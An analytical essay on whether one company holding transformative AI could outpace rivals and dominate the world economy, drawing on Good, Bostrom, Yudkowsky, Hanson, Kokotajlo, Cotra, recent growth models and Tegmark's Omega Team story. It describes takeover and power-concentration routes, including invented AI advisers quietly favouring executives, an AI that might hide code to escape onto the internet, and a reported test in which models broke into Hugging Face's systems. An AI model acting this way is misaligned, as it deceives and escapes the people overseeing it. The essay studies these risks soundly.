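# How one company with sole control of transformative AI could come to dominate the economy

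## What the single-developer scenario claims

In the single-developer scenario, one organisation alone holds the most capable artificial intelligence (AI), uses it to out-compete everyone else, and invests the proceeds in more AI and more machines until its resources far exceed those of its rivals. In the hopeful version, it then uses its wealth and its lead to protect humanity from catastrophe. The idea goes back to the computing literature of the 1960s. The philosopher Nick Bostrom developed it more fully in his book *Superintelligence* (2014), and Max Tegmark's *Life 3.0* (2017) opens with a fictional version about a secretive company project called the Omega Team.

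The scenario consists of five claims:

1. One organisation gets far ahead of all others in AI.
2. It keeps that lead, despite copying, leaks, theft and the research of its rivals.
3. It turns the work of its AI systems into money, and the money into more AI and more machines.
4. Its output grows faster than everyone else's, in the extreme case until it produces more than the rest of the world combined.
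5. It uses the result to lower existential risk, meaning the risk of human extinction or of a permanent loss of most of humanity's potential.

Each claim depends on the ones before it, except that the fifth could hold even if the fourth fails. A company could fall well short of outgrowing the world and still have the money and time to do a great deal about safety. Someone who gave each claim a 70 per cent chance, assuming the earlier ones held, would give all five together about a 17 per cent chance.

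### The size of the change

Transformative AI means AI that changes the economy at least as much as the industrial revolution did. Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation that built its AI funding around the term in 2016, found that most people who read the definition thought it meant something much smaller, closer to the "fourth industrial revolution" of popular discussion. To show the intended scale, it charted six measures of human empowerment and well-being across recorded history. On those measures, the change after the industrial revolution was far larger than the effect of the Black Death, the Scientific Revolution or the two world wars. Open Philanthropy put the chance of developing such AI by 2036 at 10 per cent or more, and called this view very contentious.

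Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can do nearly all the economically valuable work people can do. This defines AGI by its abilities, whereas transformative AI is defined by its effects, so a system can meet one definition without meeting the other. Regulation might keep a very able system from being used, and a narrower system might still transform whole industries. METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI systems, notes that some definitions of AGI are themselves economic, such as a system that generates $100 billion in profits or one that brings world economic growth to 10 per cent a year. At that rate the world economy would double in a little over seven years.

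AI of either kind runs on compute, the chips and data centres that developers use to train and operate their systems. The AI supplies cognitive labour, which is work done by thinking, such as research, programming and planning. It does not by itself supply physical capital such as factories, power plants and robots. The third claim is therefore easier to support for cognitive labour, which a company can sell over the internet, than for physical capital, which it has to build or buy.

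### Good's argument

The British statistician I. J. Good, who had worked with Alan Turing on early computer designs, sketched the reasoning behind the first claim in *The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence* (1962). He reasoned that if engineers could build a machine with the latent intelligence of a small lizard, they could probably build one with that of a baby at many times the expense, and one with that of a baby Newton for a little more. They could then teach the machine how it was made and ask it to design a larger and more economical one. Good guessed that all this would happen in 1978.

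Good's *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965) gives the classic version of the argument. It defines an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses any person in every intellectual activity. Designing machines is one of those activities, so such a machine could design better machines than people can, and those machines could design better ones again. Good called the result an "intelligence explosion" and concluded that the first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people need ever make, provided that it was "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control". That condition is an early statement of the alignment problem, which is how to get an AI system to pursue the aims its developers or users intend.

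The intelligence explosion that Good thought unquestionable could die out if each machine improves its successor by less than the one before. In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, Yudkowsky (2013) asked how much additional thinking power an AI gets back for the thinking it invests in improving itself. He borrowed the multiplication factor *k* from nuclear physics, where it is the average number of new neutrons that result from each neutron in a pile of uranium. The reaction grows if *k* is above 1 and dies out if it is below 1. In the first man-made chain reaction, in Chicago in 1942, *k* was 1.0006 and the neutron count doubled every two minutes. It grew that slowly only because uranium emits a small share of its neutrons with a delay. If the neutrons emitted without delay had reached the same *k* on their own, the count would have doubled every tenth of a second.

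Yudkowsky then set out three cases for AI. In the first, the fizzle, each further gain in performance takes exponentially more work, so an amount of work *w* returns only log(*w*). Reinvestment barely helps. With base-10 logarithms and *w* at 1,000, the first return is 3, and reinvesting it raises the next return to about 3.001. In the second, combustion, AI speeds up growth across the whole economy, but each system contributes only a tiny fraction of the progress. Yudkowsky associated this view with the economist Robin Hanson, who predicted that the world economy would come to double in between a month and a year. In the third, the explosion, the first system to get sustained returns from improving itself pulls ahead of everything else before anyone has needed to build a new chip factory.

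Only the third case leads directly to a single dominant developer. Under combustion, the world could grow at an unprecedented rate without any company gaining on the others, so it is a mistake, though a common one, to infer dominance from fast growth alone. Yudkowsky argued for the explosion case, partly from the evolution of human intelligence, but he presented the returns as an open problem and had no measured value of *k* for AI.

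### Singleton and decisive strategic advantage

If one actor does pull away, two of Bostrom's terms describe where that could lead, and people often confuse them. *What is a Singleton?* (Bostrom, 2005) defines a "singleton" as a world order with a single decision-making agency at the highest level. The agency can prevent any internal or external threat to its supremacy and can effectively control the major features of its domain, including taxation and the allocation of territory. The definition leaves open who rules and how, so a singleton could be a democratic world republic, a dictatorship, a superintelligent machine (one far better than people at nearly all thinking) or even a self-enforcing moral code. Life under a singleton could be as varied as life in a liberal state.

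A decisive strategic advantage is a position that one actor holds, and it may exist before a singleton does. Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025) quotes Bostrom's definition from *Superintelligence*: technological and other advantages "sufficient to enable it to achieve complete world domination". An actor may have this advantage without using it, and a singleton may come about without anyone having it, for instance by treaty.

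Neither term is inherently economic. People usually picture a decisive strategic advantage as military, but Forethought, a research organisation, described an economic route to one. An actor that grew faster than everyone else for long enough would eventually produce more than all of them combined, without attacking anyone or breaking any international norm. The fourth claim is about outgrowing the world in this way.

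### A company, a company with a state, a bloc

How plausible the scenario looks depends greatly on who the actor is, but much writing on the subject refers only to "whoever leads".

Dominating the economy is hardest for a company acting alone. Forethought describes this scenario in two steps. The company first gains a monopoly on frontier AI, the most capable models of the day, perhaps by being the first to automate its own research, and entrenches it by buying up compute, lobbying, or even sabotaging its rivals. It would then control nearly all of the world's cognitive labour, adjusted for quality. Next, it has to turn that control into more than half of the world's physical capital before a competitor catches up. Forethought calls this plausible but unlikely, and it would have to happen without government intervention. The company would also start with a very small share of the economy.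 *Extreme power concentration*, a problem profile from the careers advice organisation 80,000 Hours, notes that no company today earns as much as 1 per cent of world output. The United States accounts for about a quarter.

A government can also tax a company, regulate it, break it up or take it over. In a discussion of Bostrom's book under KatjaGrace's *Superintelligence 7* (2014), the AI researcher Paul Christiano wrote that he thought a state was significantly more likely to confiscate an economically dominant firm's productive assets than such a firm was to get away with stealing the world's resources. He made an exception for very fast changes in capability, especially those that surprised most of the world.

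In the second version, the company has the state's support or has partly become the state. 80,000 Hours illustrates this with an invented firm, Apex AI, whose systems learn in 2029 to do AI research as well as human scientists. Rivals, some of them Chinese, are only months behind, so the US government consolidates all American AI development in a classified programme, Project Fortress. Apex obtains three of the nine seats on the programme's governing council and supplies the council's security systems, data analysis and AI advisers. By 2035, its executives and those of one other company could seize control outright, but they do not need to, because AI systems that quietly favour them draft most of the proposals and evaluate the options. Christiano relied on the state's power to confiscate, which offers little protection here.

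The third version concerns a whole country or a bloc of allies. *The Free World Must Prevail*, part of the *Situational Awareness* essay series by former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner, argues forcefully that whoever leads on superintelligence will have a decisive military advantage, so the United States must win. RAND, the American policy research institute, also compares blocs when it models a "decisive economic advantage", an early lead that compounds until followers can no longer catch up. Blocs have armies, tax revenue and territory. They also start much closer to dominating the world economy than a single company does, since Forethought estimates that the United States and its allies already account for more than half of world output.

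Evidence for one version does not carry over to another. A participant in the 2014 discussion gave the American atomic monopoly of 1945 as an example of a decisive strategic advantage. Another doubted it because the Soviet Union had survived far greater losses in 1941 and 1942. Katja Grace, who ran the discussion, thought the example plausible for the United States but observed that no small group could easily have done the same. A company is, however, better placed than a country to keep its technology to itself. A country would have to stop its own firms from selling the technology abroad, whereas a company is more likely to act as a single unit and, as Forethought argues, to make only the trades that help it stay ahead.

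All three versions contrast with a world of several evenly matched developers, which is roughly the situation today. Ajeya Cotra writes on the blog Planned Obsolescence that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google have stayed within a few months of one another for the last couple of years and that their products are fairly interchangeable. Customers can switch, and no developer can charge whatever it likes. Cotra does not expect this to be stable if AI greatly accelerates AI research, because the same gap in months would then be a much larger gap in ability. In an invented example, if capability doubles every year, a three-month lead makes a developer's AI about 19 per cent more capable than its rival's, but if capability doubles every month, the same lead makes it eight times as capable.

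### Hope and fear

Some people who take the scenario seriously want it to happen, or at least see possible benefits in it. In his 1962 essay, Good thought there should eventually be only one such machine, controlled by the United Nations, because several might come into conflict. Bostrom argues more generally for a singleton of a good type, on the grounds that a world with many independent powers at the top may be unable to stop an arms race they would all prefer to avoid, while a single agency could stop it.

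Applied to AI companies, the argument is that a developer that delays a release to test it loses ground to competitors that do not, while a developer without competitors is free of that pressure. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models this formally. Firms in the model divide scarce resources between speed, which raises the chance of reaching AGI first, and safety, which lowers the risk of doom but slows them down. When more firms share the same pool of resources, more of the pool goes to speed, and AGI is more dangerous when it arrives. Beyond a critical market size, firms keep racing even though reaching AGI has a negative expected value for them. These results rest on assumed incentives, with no data on how real laboratories behave, and consolidation improves welfare in the model only in some environments.

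Others also fear this concentration of power. Cotra worries that if one company's AI outclassed every other system, the police and the military would have to rely on that company for protection against its own product, and she holds that private companies should not have the power of nation states. She concedes that keeping several developers at a similar level leaves each of them less room for safety work. Bostrom, though interested in the benefits of a singleton, warned that it puts all the eggs in one basket. When an ordinary state goes wrong, other states can overtake it, intervene, take in its emigrants or set a better example, but there would be no other states to do this for a bad singleton. 80,000 Hours adds that competing to become the sole developer might make everyone more reckless, whatever happened after someone won, and that such power could prove permanent, a condition known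 as lock-in.

People who hope for the single-developer scenario and people who fear it both assume that whoever builds the system will be able to direct it. The physicist Anthony Aguirre rejects this assumption in his essay Keep the Future Human. He argues that the state that develops AGI probably will not be able to control it and will not gain power from it either, which would mean that no one wins a race to build it first.

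### Economic, technical and moral claims

Aguirre's objection is technical, and revenue or growth figures could not answer it. The first claim, that one laboratory can pull away from its rivals, is also mainly technical. It depends on how strongly AI progress speeds up further AI research, and the evidence comes from measuring what AI systems can do and how much they speed up building their successors. Keeping the lead depends partly on security engineering and partly on markets and law, because rivals can catch up by stealing files, hiring staff or spending more.

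The third and fourth claims are economic. The relevant evidence includes company accounts, models of growth, and the record of how earlier technologies spread from leaders to followers. Both claims concern the leader's position relative to others, so evidence that AI will make the world much richer gives some support to the third and hardly any to the fourth, unless it also shows why the leader's share should rise.

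The fifth claim assumes that more money and time can make AI safer, and that the company would use them for this even when nobody could force it to. Even if both assumptions are true, whether any company should hold such a position is a separate moral question. 80,000 Hours gives a fair bit of weight to the intuition that handing the future to a handful of people is wrong, and describes its more specific arguments about the harm as brittle. Someone who shares that intuition could accept the first four claims and still want to prevent the outcome. But people who think competition carries a very high risk of extinction might accept a sole developer as the lesser evil.

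## How one developer could pull ahead and stay ahead

Cotra argues that when progress is faster, the same gap in months becomes a larger gap in ability. Her argument centres on "AI research parity", roughly the point at which AI does AI research as well as people do. She writes on Planned Obsolescence that there is a good chance a company a few months ahead at that point would quickly develop superhuman AI vastly more powerful than anything its competitors had.

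Suppose two developers follow the same path three months apart, and each speeds up tenfold when it reaches research parity. In the three months after the leader reaches parity, it makes progress that would have taken 30 months at the old pace, while the follower, still at that pace, makes three months of progress. The leader's advantage therefore grows from three months to 30 (3 + 30 − 3). The follower then reaches parity and speeds up too, and the gap stays at 30 months of old-pace progress for as long as both continue at the new speed.

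The follower is still three months behind the leader, but the gap in capability is roughly the length of the lead multiplied by the current pace of progress, so it widens when progress speeds up and narrows when progress slows. The leader has only three months to use any particular advantage before its rival has it too.

### When the gap closes

The gap later narrows if the returns to research fall quickly. Suppose the same two developers each run out of easy discoveries after 30 months' worth of progress, and their pace then returns to normal. The follower makes the same discoveries in its own three-month burst, while the leader advances by only three months. Within half a year, the gap has grown from three months to 30 and shrunk back to three. If progress stopped altogether once the easy discoveries ran out, the follower would catch up completely.

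Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, state the condition exactly. They track algorithmic efficiency, which rises when a developer needs less training compute to reach a given level of capability. Past discoveries can make new ones easier or harder to find. They also make AI more capable, and more capable AI helps find the next discoveries, which is the core feedback loop. The strength of each link is an elasticity, the percentage change in one quantity that follows from a 1 per cent change in another. The total is:

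direct effect of past discoveries on new ones + (effect of capability on discovery × effect of efficiency on capability)

If the total is above 1, the growth rate keeps rising even with a fixed number of researchers and chips. At 1, growth is exponential. Below 1, growth slows toward zero.

The same total determines whether a developer's lead in efficiency shrinks or grows, provided each developer uses only its own discoveries. With a total of 0.5, efficiency grows with the square of time. A developer that starts three months before its rival is 78 per cent more efficient than the rival one year after starting, but only 11 per cent more efficient after five years. With a total of 1, the ratio of their efficiencies stays constant, and above 1 it keeps growing.

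In industries from agriculture to semiconductors, the direct effect alone is well below 1. Historical studies of software and AI algorithms also find that it does not reach the threshold without other feedback loops. Self-sustaining acceleration therefore depends on how much AI itself adds to research.

That contribution could also produce only a short spurt of progress. Cunningham and colleagues expect AI to help more with some parts of model training than with others. If training requires two processes and AI makes only one cheaper, the cost of the other soon limits further gains. Some improvements also have a low ceiling. Code that uses chips at 50 per cent of their potential, for example, can become at most twice as efficient. A developer could pull ahead through gains of this kind, then stall while its rivals catch up.

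*Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (Burtsev, 2026) uses a "reproduction number", χ*a*/σ, to model whether improvements in AI compound. Here *a* is the potential gain in research productivity from more capable AI, χ is the fraction of that gain that survives testing, training and deployment, and σ is the rate at which research gets harder. If the number is above 1, the same threshold as for Yudkowsky's *k*, a small improvement compounds from one development cycle to the next. In the basic model, extra money and researchers speed up progress without changing the number, so a rich developer can progress very fast even if its improvements don't compound.

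Even in that regime, the length of a developer's development cycle limits how fast it can pull ahead, however much it spends. A small advantage grows at a rate of at most the logarithm of the reproduction number divided by the length of the cycle. With a reproduction number of 1.5 and a six-month cycle, both invented for illustration, the advantage would take at least ten months to double. A company that wanted to pull away in weeks would need much shorter cycles or a much larger reproduction number.

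### One project or the whole economy

The discussion so far treats each developer as if it worked alone. In 2008 Yudkowsky and Hanson debated whether that is realistic on the blog Overcoming Bias. Both expected machine intelligence to transform the world, but they disagreed over whether the takeoff would be local, with a single project overtaking everyone else, or would spread across the economy as earlier transformations had.

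Yudkowsky thought rapid AI progress would be concentrated in one project, because an AI that could rewrite its own design would not have to wait for outside suppliers or customers. He pointed to human evolution, in which fairly modest changes to the primate brain let one species leave the others far behind. He also doubted that AI projects could easily swap parts of their systems, because knowledge stored in one design might be useless in another.

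Hanson pointed out that farming and industry had each raised growth rates enormously, yet no small group had taken the whole gain. He thought most progress comes from many small innovations scattered among people who trade with one another, and that AI projects that shared their work would beat those that did not. He tested Yudkowsky's picture with an imaginary company called UberTool, which asks investors for a few million dollars. It has found a set of tools that improve one another, and it plans to keep the improvements secret until its costs are low enough to enter and dominate most industries. Hanson asked what evidence would persuade an investor that such a plan had even a tiny chance.

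UberTool is nearly a small-scale version of the single-developer scenario. Whether it could work depends on how much of a project's progress comes from inside the project and how easily its improvements spread to others. The past few years favour Hanson's view, since several developers have stayed within months of one another. But AI did little of the research for most of that time, so the feedback that Yudkowsky's argument depends on was weak. Those years are therefore poor evidence of what would happen if that feedback became strong.

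### Kokotajlo's model of hoarded ideas

The forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo argued for something like Yudkowsky's conclusion from Hanson's premises. In 2019 he granted that AI might resemble the Industrial Revolution, only 10 to 100 times faster, with steady progress in many places. He still gave at least a 30 per cent chance that one project would gain the ability to take over the world. He argued that several times in the past 300 years, the strongest state could have conquered the whole world as it had been 30 years earlier. If history ran 10 to 100 times faster, a lead of three to 0.3 years should be enough.

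Kokotajlo used a toy model to explain how a project could build such a lead without discovering more ideas than everyone else combined. Each project discovers ideas and chooses whether to publish or hoard them. It can use its own hoard plus everything others have published, and the more ideas it can use, the faster it finds new ones. The project with the largest hoard therefore has the most ideas to work with, and its advantage grows. Kokotajlo doubted that leaks and spying would speed up by anything like tenfold, because they depend on people and institutions. He noted that even with spies inside the Manhattan Project, the Soviet Union took another four years to build its first bomb.

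One reader objected to the comparison with states, arguing that a project 30 years ahead of the world is like a single company sent back 30 years in time, and that it is much less obvious that a company could conquer anything.

Kokotajlo (2021) raised the more damaging objection to his own argument in *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA* (DSA means decisive strategic advantage). He wrote that he had confused a lead in ideas with a lead in time. Suppose the world produces 100 ideas a year and the leader has hoarded 300, a lead of three years. If the world speeds up to 1,000 ideas a year, the same hoard is a lead of less than four months. The leader would need to hoard 3,000 ideas to stay three years ahead.

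He compared the projects to two identical cars accelerating on the ramp to a motorway. If one enters three seconds before the other, the distance between them grows, but the time gap stays at three seconds. This represents projects that each rely only on their own ideas. If the leader produces only 10 per cent of its new ideas in-house and takes the other 90 per cent from public research, the effect is like a strong wind pushing both cars equally. The distance between them then grows only slightly, and the time gap shrinks sharply.

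Kokotajlo concluded that a leader producing only a small share of the world's progress automatically tends to lose ground. But he thought a company doing 30 per cent of the strategically relevant research at the start of a takeoff lasting several years would probably gain a decisive advantage.

If progress became ten times faster, the three-month lead would equal two and a half years of progress at the old pace, far short of the 30 years he thought decisive. If it became a hundred times faster, the lead would equal 25 years, which comes close. By his measure, today's gaps between the top developers would therefore be decisive only near the upper end of his range.

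### Hoarding and trading

In discussing the 2019 argument, Paul Christiano criticized the toy model for leaving out trade. He argued that companies constantly pay to use other people's private innovations. A company that refuses to sell its technology has less money to spend on chips, data and research, so it falls behind companies that do sell. If its technology made it far more productive than everyone else, it would grow fastest by selling products. It would need the rest of the economy anyway, if only for physical capital.

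Kokotajlo replied that investors and parent companies can keep a project going for years, as Google's parent company was doing with DeepMind, which was then losing about a billion dollars a year. Other participants doubted that such support could last in an economy growing as fast as he assumed. AI research might by then take a tenth of world output, and backers who could afford a project one year would be far poorer than its competitors' backers a few years later. Kokotajlo largely accepted this, but pointed out that a government could tax the whole booming economy to fund a project that shared nothing. This exception helps a company with state backing more than one without it.

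Wei Dai, another participant, suggested that a company could sell the work of its AI while keeping the software private, much as Google sells advertising around its search engine without publishing the algorithm. AI companies now do this when they sell access to their models over the internet. This answers much of Christiano's objection, because the company earns revenue without giving up the design, although rivals can still learn a good deal from a model's answers.

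Burtsev models sharing among developers by letting an advance at one laboratory raise productivity at others. The field as a whole can then become self-amplifying even when no single laboratory is. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that two equal laboratories each have a reproduction number of 0.7 from their own work and gain another 0.5 from their rival's. Advances shared by both laboratories compound, because 0.7 + 0.5 is 1.2, which is above 1, while a lead by one over the other fades, because 0.7 − 0.5 is only 0.2. The whole field accelerates and no laboratory pulls ahead, which is close to what Hanson predicted.

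If one of the two stops sharing but keeps learning from the other, the number for the pair falls to 0.7 and the self-amplification ends for both. A leader that stops sharing too early could therefore end the acceleration it was counting on. Stopping becomes much safer once the leader's own research loop is above 1 without outside help.

### Ways to hold a monopoly on frontier AI

If a company did get a temporary lead, it would have to take deliberate steps to keep it. Tom Davidson of Forethought lists several, the first of which is to buy up the vast majority of AI chips. The company could pay more for each chip than its rivals can because its better algorithms would let it do more with the chip. Owning the chips may also be necessary to benefit from the algorithms. Cunningham and colleagues cite evidence that much algorithmic progress has worked best at large scale. In the extreme case they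 model, better algorithms eventually stop improving capability until the developer has more training compute.

A company that cornered the market in AI chips would have to keep buying more to maintain its share. Cunningham and colleagues quote an estimate that the world's AI computing capacity grows about 3.3-fold a year. At that rate, a company that owned every AI chip today and bought no more would own about 30 per cent of the total a year from now. In 2019, Christiano raised the related problem that a project with more compute than all others combined would already account for a large share of world spending if compute had become as valuable as the scenario assumes.

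Investors could pay for the chips, as Davidson expects far superior demonstrations to draw investment to the leader. This is plausible, since AI developers already get more of their budgets from outside investment than from revenue. Kokotajlo adds that a project known to be ahead attracts talented staff more easily, and that a product with more users may supply more data for improving it. All these advantages depend on people knowing about the lead, which gives the leader a reason not to keep it secret.

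The company could also lobby for favourable rules, such as ones that make it expensive for new developers to enter the market. Davidson imagines it also fighting antitrust cases in court and making the government so reliant on its services that breaking it up would severely damage the economy. These tactics might preserve a monopoly for months or years. The most aggressive tactic he lists is sabotage, such as a cyber attack on a rival's development work. In July 2026, OpenAI's models broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, which showed that the technical means exist. However, this happened during a test, and Hugging Face was not a competing developer of frontier models. A company that attacked a rival on purpose would give the government an obvious reason to step in.

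Finally, a company could keep its best model for itself. Cotra thinks it plausible that a developer with exclusive access to a vast amount of superintelligent labour could quickly design weapons that threatened even the US military. Less drastically, the company could use the model only to speed up its own research, so that competitors could neither buy access to it nor study its answers.

Developers have already begun to hold some abilities back. In 2026 Anthropic restricted the release of Claude Mythos Preview, and OpenAI limited the full cyber capabilities of GPT-6 Astra to a small group of testers because of the danger of misuse. In October OpenAI published 722 mathematics manuscripts from a model it had not released. These cases show that a developer can have, and benefit from, abilities that its customers cannot buy, though none shows a company trying to shut out its rivals. A developer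 that holds a model back gives up the revenue a full release would have earned, and that loss grows with the quality of the model.

### How long leads have lasted

So far no developer has stayed in the lead for long. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI trends, combines results from many tests into a single score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. The developer in first place on the index changed 17 times between February 2024 and June 2026, and the median stay there was about seven weeks. If any of the advantages on Davidson's list had been strong in those years, one developer should have stayed in first place for much longer.

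A developer can take first place on the index by a tiny margin, so many of the changes in first place may reflect release dates more than differences in ability. The index also excludes models that companies keep in-house, so a leader that stopped releasing its best systems could fall in the ranking while its real lead grew.

At ten times today's pace, seven weeks would bring as much progress as about 16 months do now. Pauses would also set a developer back further. Ghaffary reports in *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development* that OpenAI paused some training after the Hugging Face break-in. A leader that paused for one month while its rivals ran at ten times today's pace would give up the equivalent of ten months of progress at today's pace, more than the whole lead any developer now appears to have.

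### How much AI research AI now does

The case for a future breakaway rests on AI doing the research. In September 2026 Anthropic reported that Claude "leads" 26 per cent of the company's AI research and development, up from under 1 per cent in February. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* explains that Anthropic used a scale from AL0, where AI plays no part, to AL5, where it works with no human involved. "Leads" means AL4, where the AI completes most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises. At AL3 it does large portions of a task under close direction. More than 90 per cent of the work was at AL3 or above, and none of the areas measured had reached AL5. About 30,000 AI agents were at work at any one time on the company's most-used internal platform.

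Anthropic built the index from internal records such as Slack messages. According to Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work*, the company acknowledges that the industry has no standard method for such measurements and that using AI to judge AI's own work carries risks. The rise is too large to dismiss easily as measurement error, but the exact level is less reliable, and nobody can yet compare it with other developers' levels.

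AI can also do a substantial share of the work without greatly speeding it up. Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 5.5, the safety and capability report released with the model, found no sustained twofold speed-up. The two findings are compatible, because if AI did 26 per cent of a project instantly and the rest took as long as before, the project would finish only about 1.35 times as fast. In practice AI also helps with the other tasks, but people still have to supervise it, and experiments still have to wait for chips. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that about 90 per cent of the compute OpenAI used for research and development in 2024 went to experiments and other training that did not directly produce a released model.

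Cunningham and colleagues also roughly estimated whether the feedback loop can sustain itself. They assumed that algorithmic efficiency and research effort both grow about threefold a year, which sets the return to research at 1. They estimated the effect of algorithmic efficiency on capability, measured by the Epoch index, at 6.5. The loop then sustains itself if each extra point on the index raises research productivity by at least 15 per cent, because 1 divided by 6.5 is about 0.15. Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point above Opus 4.7, so the newer model alone would have to make Anthropic's research 15 per cent more productive.

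Cunningham and colleagues put the actual figure at about 9 per cent a point. Opus 4.8 scores 16 points above Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025, when studies had not clearly shown that AI sped up engineers at all. Anthropic's staff later reported a fourfold gain in productivity from using Claude, which works out to about 9 per cent for each of the 16 points. Reaching the threshold would have taken about a ninefold gain over the same period, and Cunningham and colleagues think even fourfold is very likely an overestimate.

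The calculation rests on almost no direct evidence of how much a more capable model adds to research, and it leaves out the revenue from better AI, which pays for more chips. The return also seems to be rising. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute going to internal coding by AI had grown 100-fold in six months. So even if the loop has been below the threshold on average since early 2025, it could cross it soon, and the first developer to cross it would have the kind of head start that Cotra describes. In August 2025, before most of this evidence existed, experts gave a median 20 per cent chance that the growth of effective compute, which combines chips and better algorithms, would triple by 2029. Forecasters with strong track records gave 8 per cent.

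An acceleration might also be limited to certain kinds of work. Cunningham and colleagues think it is more likely in the near term for tasks whose results are easy to check, such as programming and mathematics, than for the messier work that makes up most of the economy. A developer could then be far ahead of its rivals in AI research but only slightly ahead in what it can offer a hospital or a builder.

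## How AI work becomes revenue and revenue becomes more AI

A company with the world's best AI must sell something to earn money from its lead. In the single-developer scenario, the company's AI does work that customers pay for, and the company spends the income on compute to run more AI, which does more paid work. If each round brings in more than it cost, the company grows geometrically, like savings that earn compound interest.

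Suppose the company starts with an amount of money *K*, earns a return *r* on it in each round, and reinvests a share *s* of that return. After *n* rounds it has:

*K* × (1 + *s* × *r*)ⁿ

A company that earns a 50 per cent return each quarter and reinvests half of it grows by 25 per cent a quarter, so it doubles in a little over nine months. If it earned the same return each month instead, it would double in a little over three months. Its growth therefore depends on how soon customers pay as well as how much they pay.

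In practice, the return falls as the company invests more, although the formula assumes it stays the same. Every market has a limited size, and once AI does all the work in one, more compute earns nothing extra there. Chips and data centres take time to build, so a company can have money but no more compute to buy. Customers need time to try a product and reorganise their work around it. A company that wants to hide how good its AI is must also stay small enough to escape notice. A company that reaches one of these limits may still earn a great deal every day, but its income stops compounding until it finds another market.

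### The Omega Team's business plan

The most detailed account of a company growing in this way is fiction. Tegmark's story, excerpted in Nautilus as *The Last Invention of Man* (2017), follows the Omega Team, a secret group inside a technology company. At 9 a.m. on a Friday, the team starts up Prometheus, an AI that is far worse than people at many things but very good at programming AI systems. By 2 p.m. Prometheus has reached its fifth version, and by nightfall the team is ready to make money with it.

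The team begins with Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace where people earn small sums for tasks such as transcribing audio and classifying images. Prometheus can do about half of the task categories acceptably. It writes a small, specialised program for each one, and the team runs copies on computers rented from Amazon, using thousands of accounts in the names of invented people. Every dollar spent on computing brings in more than two dollars. Customers pay after about eight hours and the team reinvests the money, so its money doubles every eight hours, or grows eightfold a day.

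By Sunday the team's income has levelled off at about $1 million a day, because it is running out of tasks and taking more would attract attention. Mint's *Anthropic’s IPO prospectus by the head-spinning numbers* cites world output of $118 trillion a year. If the team's income had kept doubling every eight hours, it would have matched that rate in another six days.

The team then looks for a bigger market. It rejects the stock market, partly because new regulations limit what it could do there and partly because it expects to earn more by selling its own products. It finds computer games more promising, because it thinks Prometheus could make a hit game in a day with $1 million of computing, and the game might bring in $250 million in a week. The investment would double eight times in eight days, growing about 3 per cent an hour. By releasing several games a day, the team expects to make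 $10 billion before long.

A security specialist on the team talks them out of releasing games, because a game needs full access to the player's computer and Prometheus could hide code in one to escape onto the internet. The same danger rules out most other software, a market worth hundreds of billions of dollars. A company that doubts it can control its AI may therefore have to pass up the most profitable work, a limit that the growth formula leaves out.

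Films and television series seem safer because people can see what they contain. The first animated film uses most of one day's $1 million. The following Friday, the team opens a streaming site with three series of three episodes each. The first episode of each series is free, and the others cost 49 cents each. Within the first month, the team adds dozens of new series in all the major languages. The site earns $10 million a day within a month of opening, overtakes Netflix after two months, and earns more than $100 million a day after three.

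Income has grown tenfold between the first month and the third, or about 3.3 doublings in 60 days. That is one doubling every 18 days, compared with every eight hours at the start. The new market is far larger, but viewers have to hear about the site, try it and tell their friends, and Prometheus cannot speed that up as it can programming. At $100 million a day, the company earns about $36.5 billion a year, or 0.03 per cent of world output. If its income kept doubling every 18 days, it would take another seven months to match the rest of the world's output.

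The story's timeline is much longer than that. The team has shell companies build data centres around the world to avoid renting suspicious amounts of computing. It also hires scientists and engineers in several places and gives them research reports written by Prometheus, pretending that each report comes from colleagues at another site. Within two years they are making far better computer hardware than anyone else, and the team uses it only to upgrade Prometheus.

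Meanwhile, apparently unconnected start-ups release inventions including a battery that holds twice as much energy in half the mass, a cheap solar panel with twice the usual efficiency, and a promising cancer drug. Robotics companies gradually replace most workers in industries from farming to construction. The team owns all these businesses through intermediaries. It spends much of the profits on community projects, often hiring people its companies have put out of work, and the goodwill helps its later political programme.

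Tegmark invented the timings, so they are not evidence of how fast a real company could grow. But he made nearly every assumption in the company's favour: nobody else has a comparable AI, nobody discovers the secret, and Amazon always has computers to rent. Even so, the company's growth slows more than fiftyfold within three months. It keeps growing only because it moves into larger markets, and each new market takes longer to win.

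### How fast the income of AI companies has grown

Real AI companies have grown much more slowly than the Omegas, though extremely fast by any other standard. Anthropic usually reports a run rate, which is recent revenue scaled up to a full year. The first two figures below come from Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic Raises $13B At $183B Valuation*, and the next two from Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic's run-rate revenue skyrockets past USD 30 billion mark*. The July figure comes from a Reuters report based on one unnamed source. The last is Anthropic's own figure, as reported in EconoTimes' *Anthropic Reports $81 Billion Run-Rate Revenue as of Oct. 31, 2026* (2026).

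| Date | Anthropic's run rate | Approximate doubling time since the previous date |
|---|---|---|
| Start of 2025 | $1 billion | |
| August 2025 | $5 billion | 3 months |
| End of 2025 | $9 billion | 5 months |
| April 2026 | $30 billion | 2 months |
| End of July 2026 | $65 billion | 3½ months |
| End of October 2026 | $81 billion | 9 months |

OpenAI's run rate was near $70 billion in September 2026, according to an Axios report that also relied on unnamed sources.

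When a company is growing quickly, its run rate can be far from the revenue it books. Anthropic ended 2025 with a run rate of about $9 billion, but its revenue for the year was $4.59 billion, as Mint's *Anthropic made $33 billion in 9 months* reports. Anthropic first published its accounts in October 2026, when it applied to sell shares to the public, and they also show its growth slowing. Revenue in the second quarter of 2026 was $11.6 billion, about two and a half times the first quarter's $4.7 billion, according to Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s financials are surprisingly strong*. It then rose 47 per cent to $16.96 billion in the third, according to The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026).

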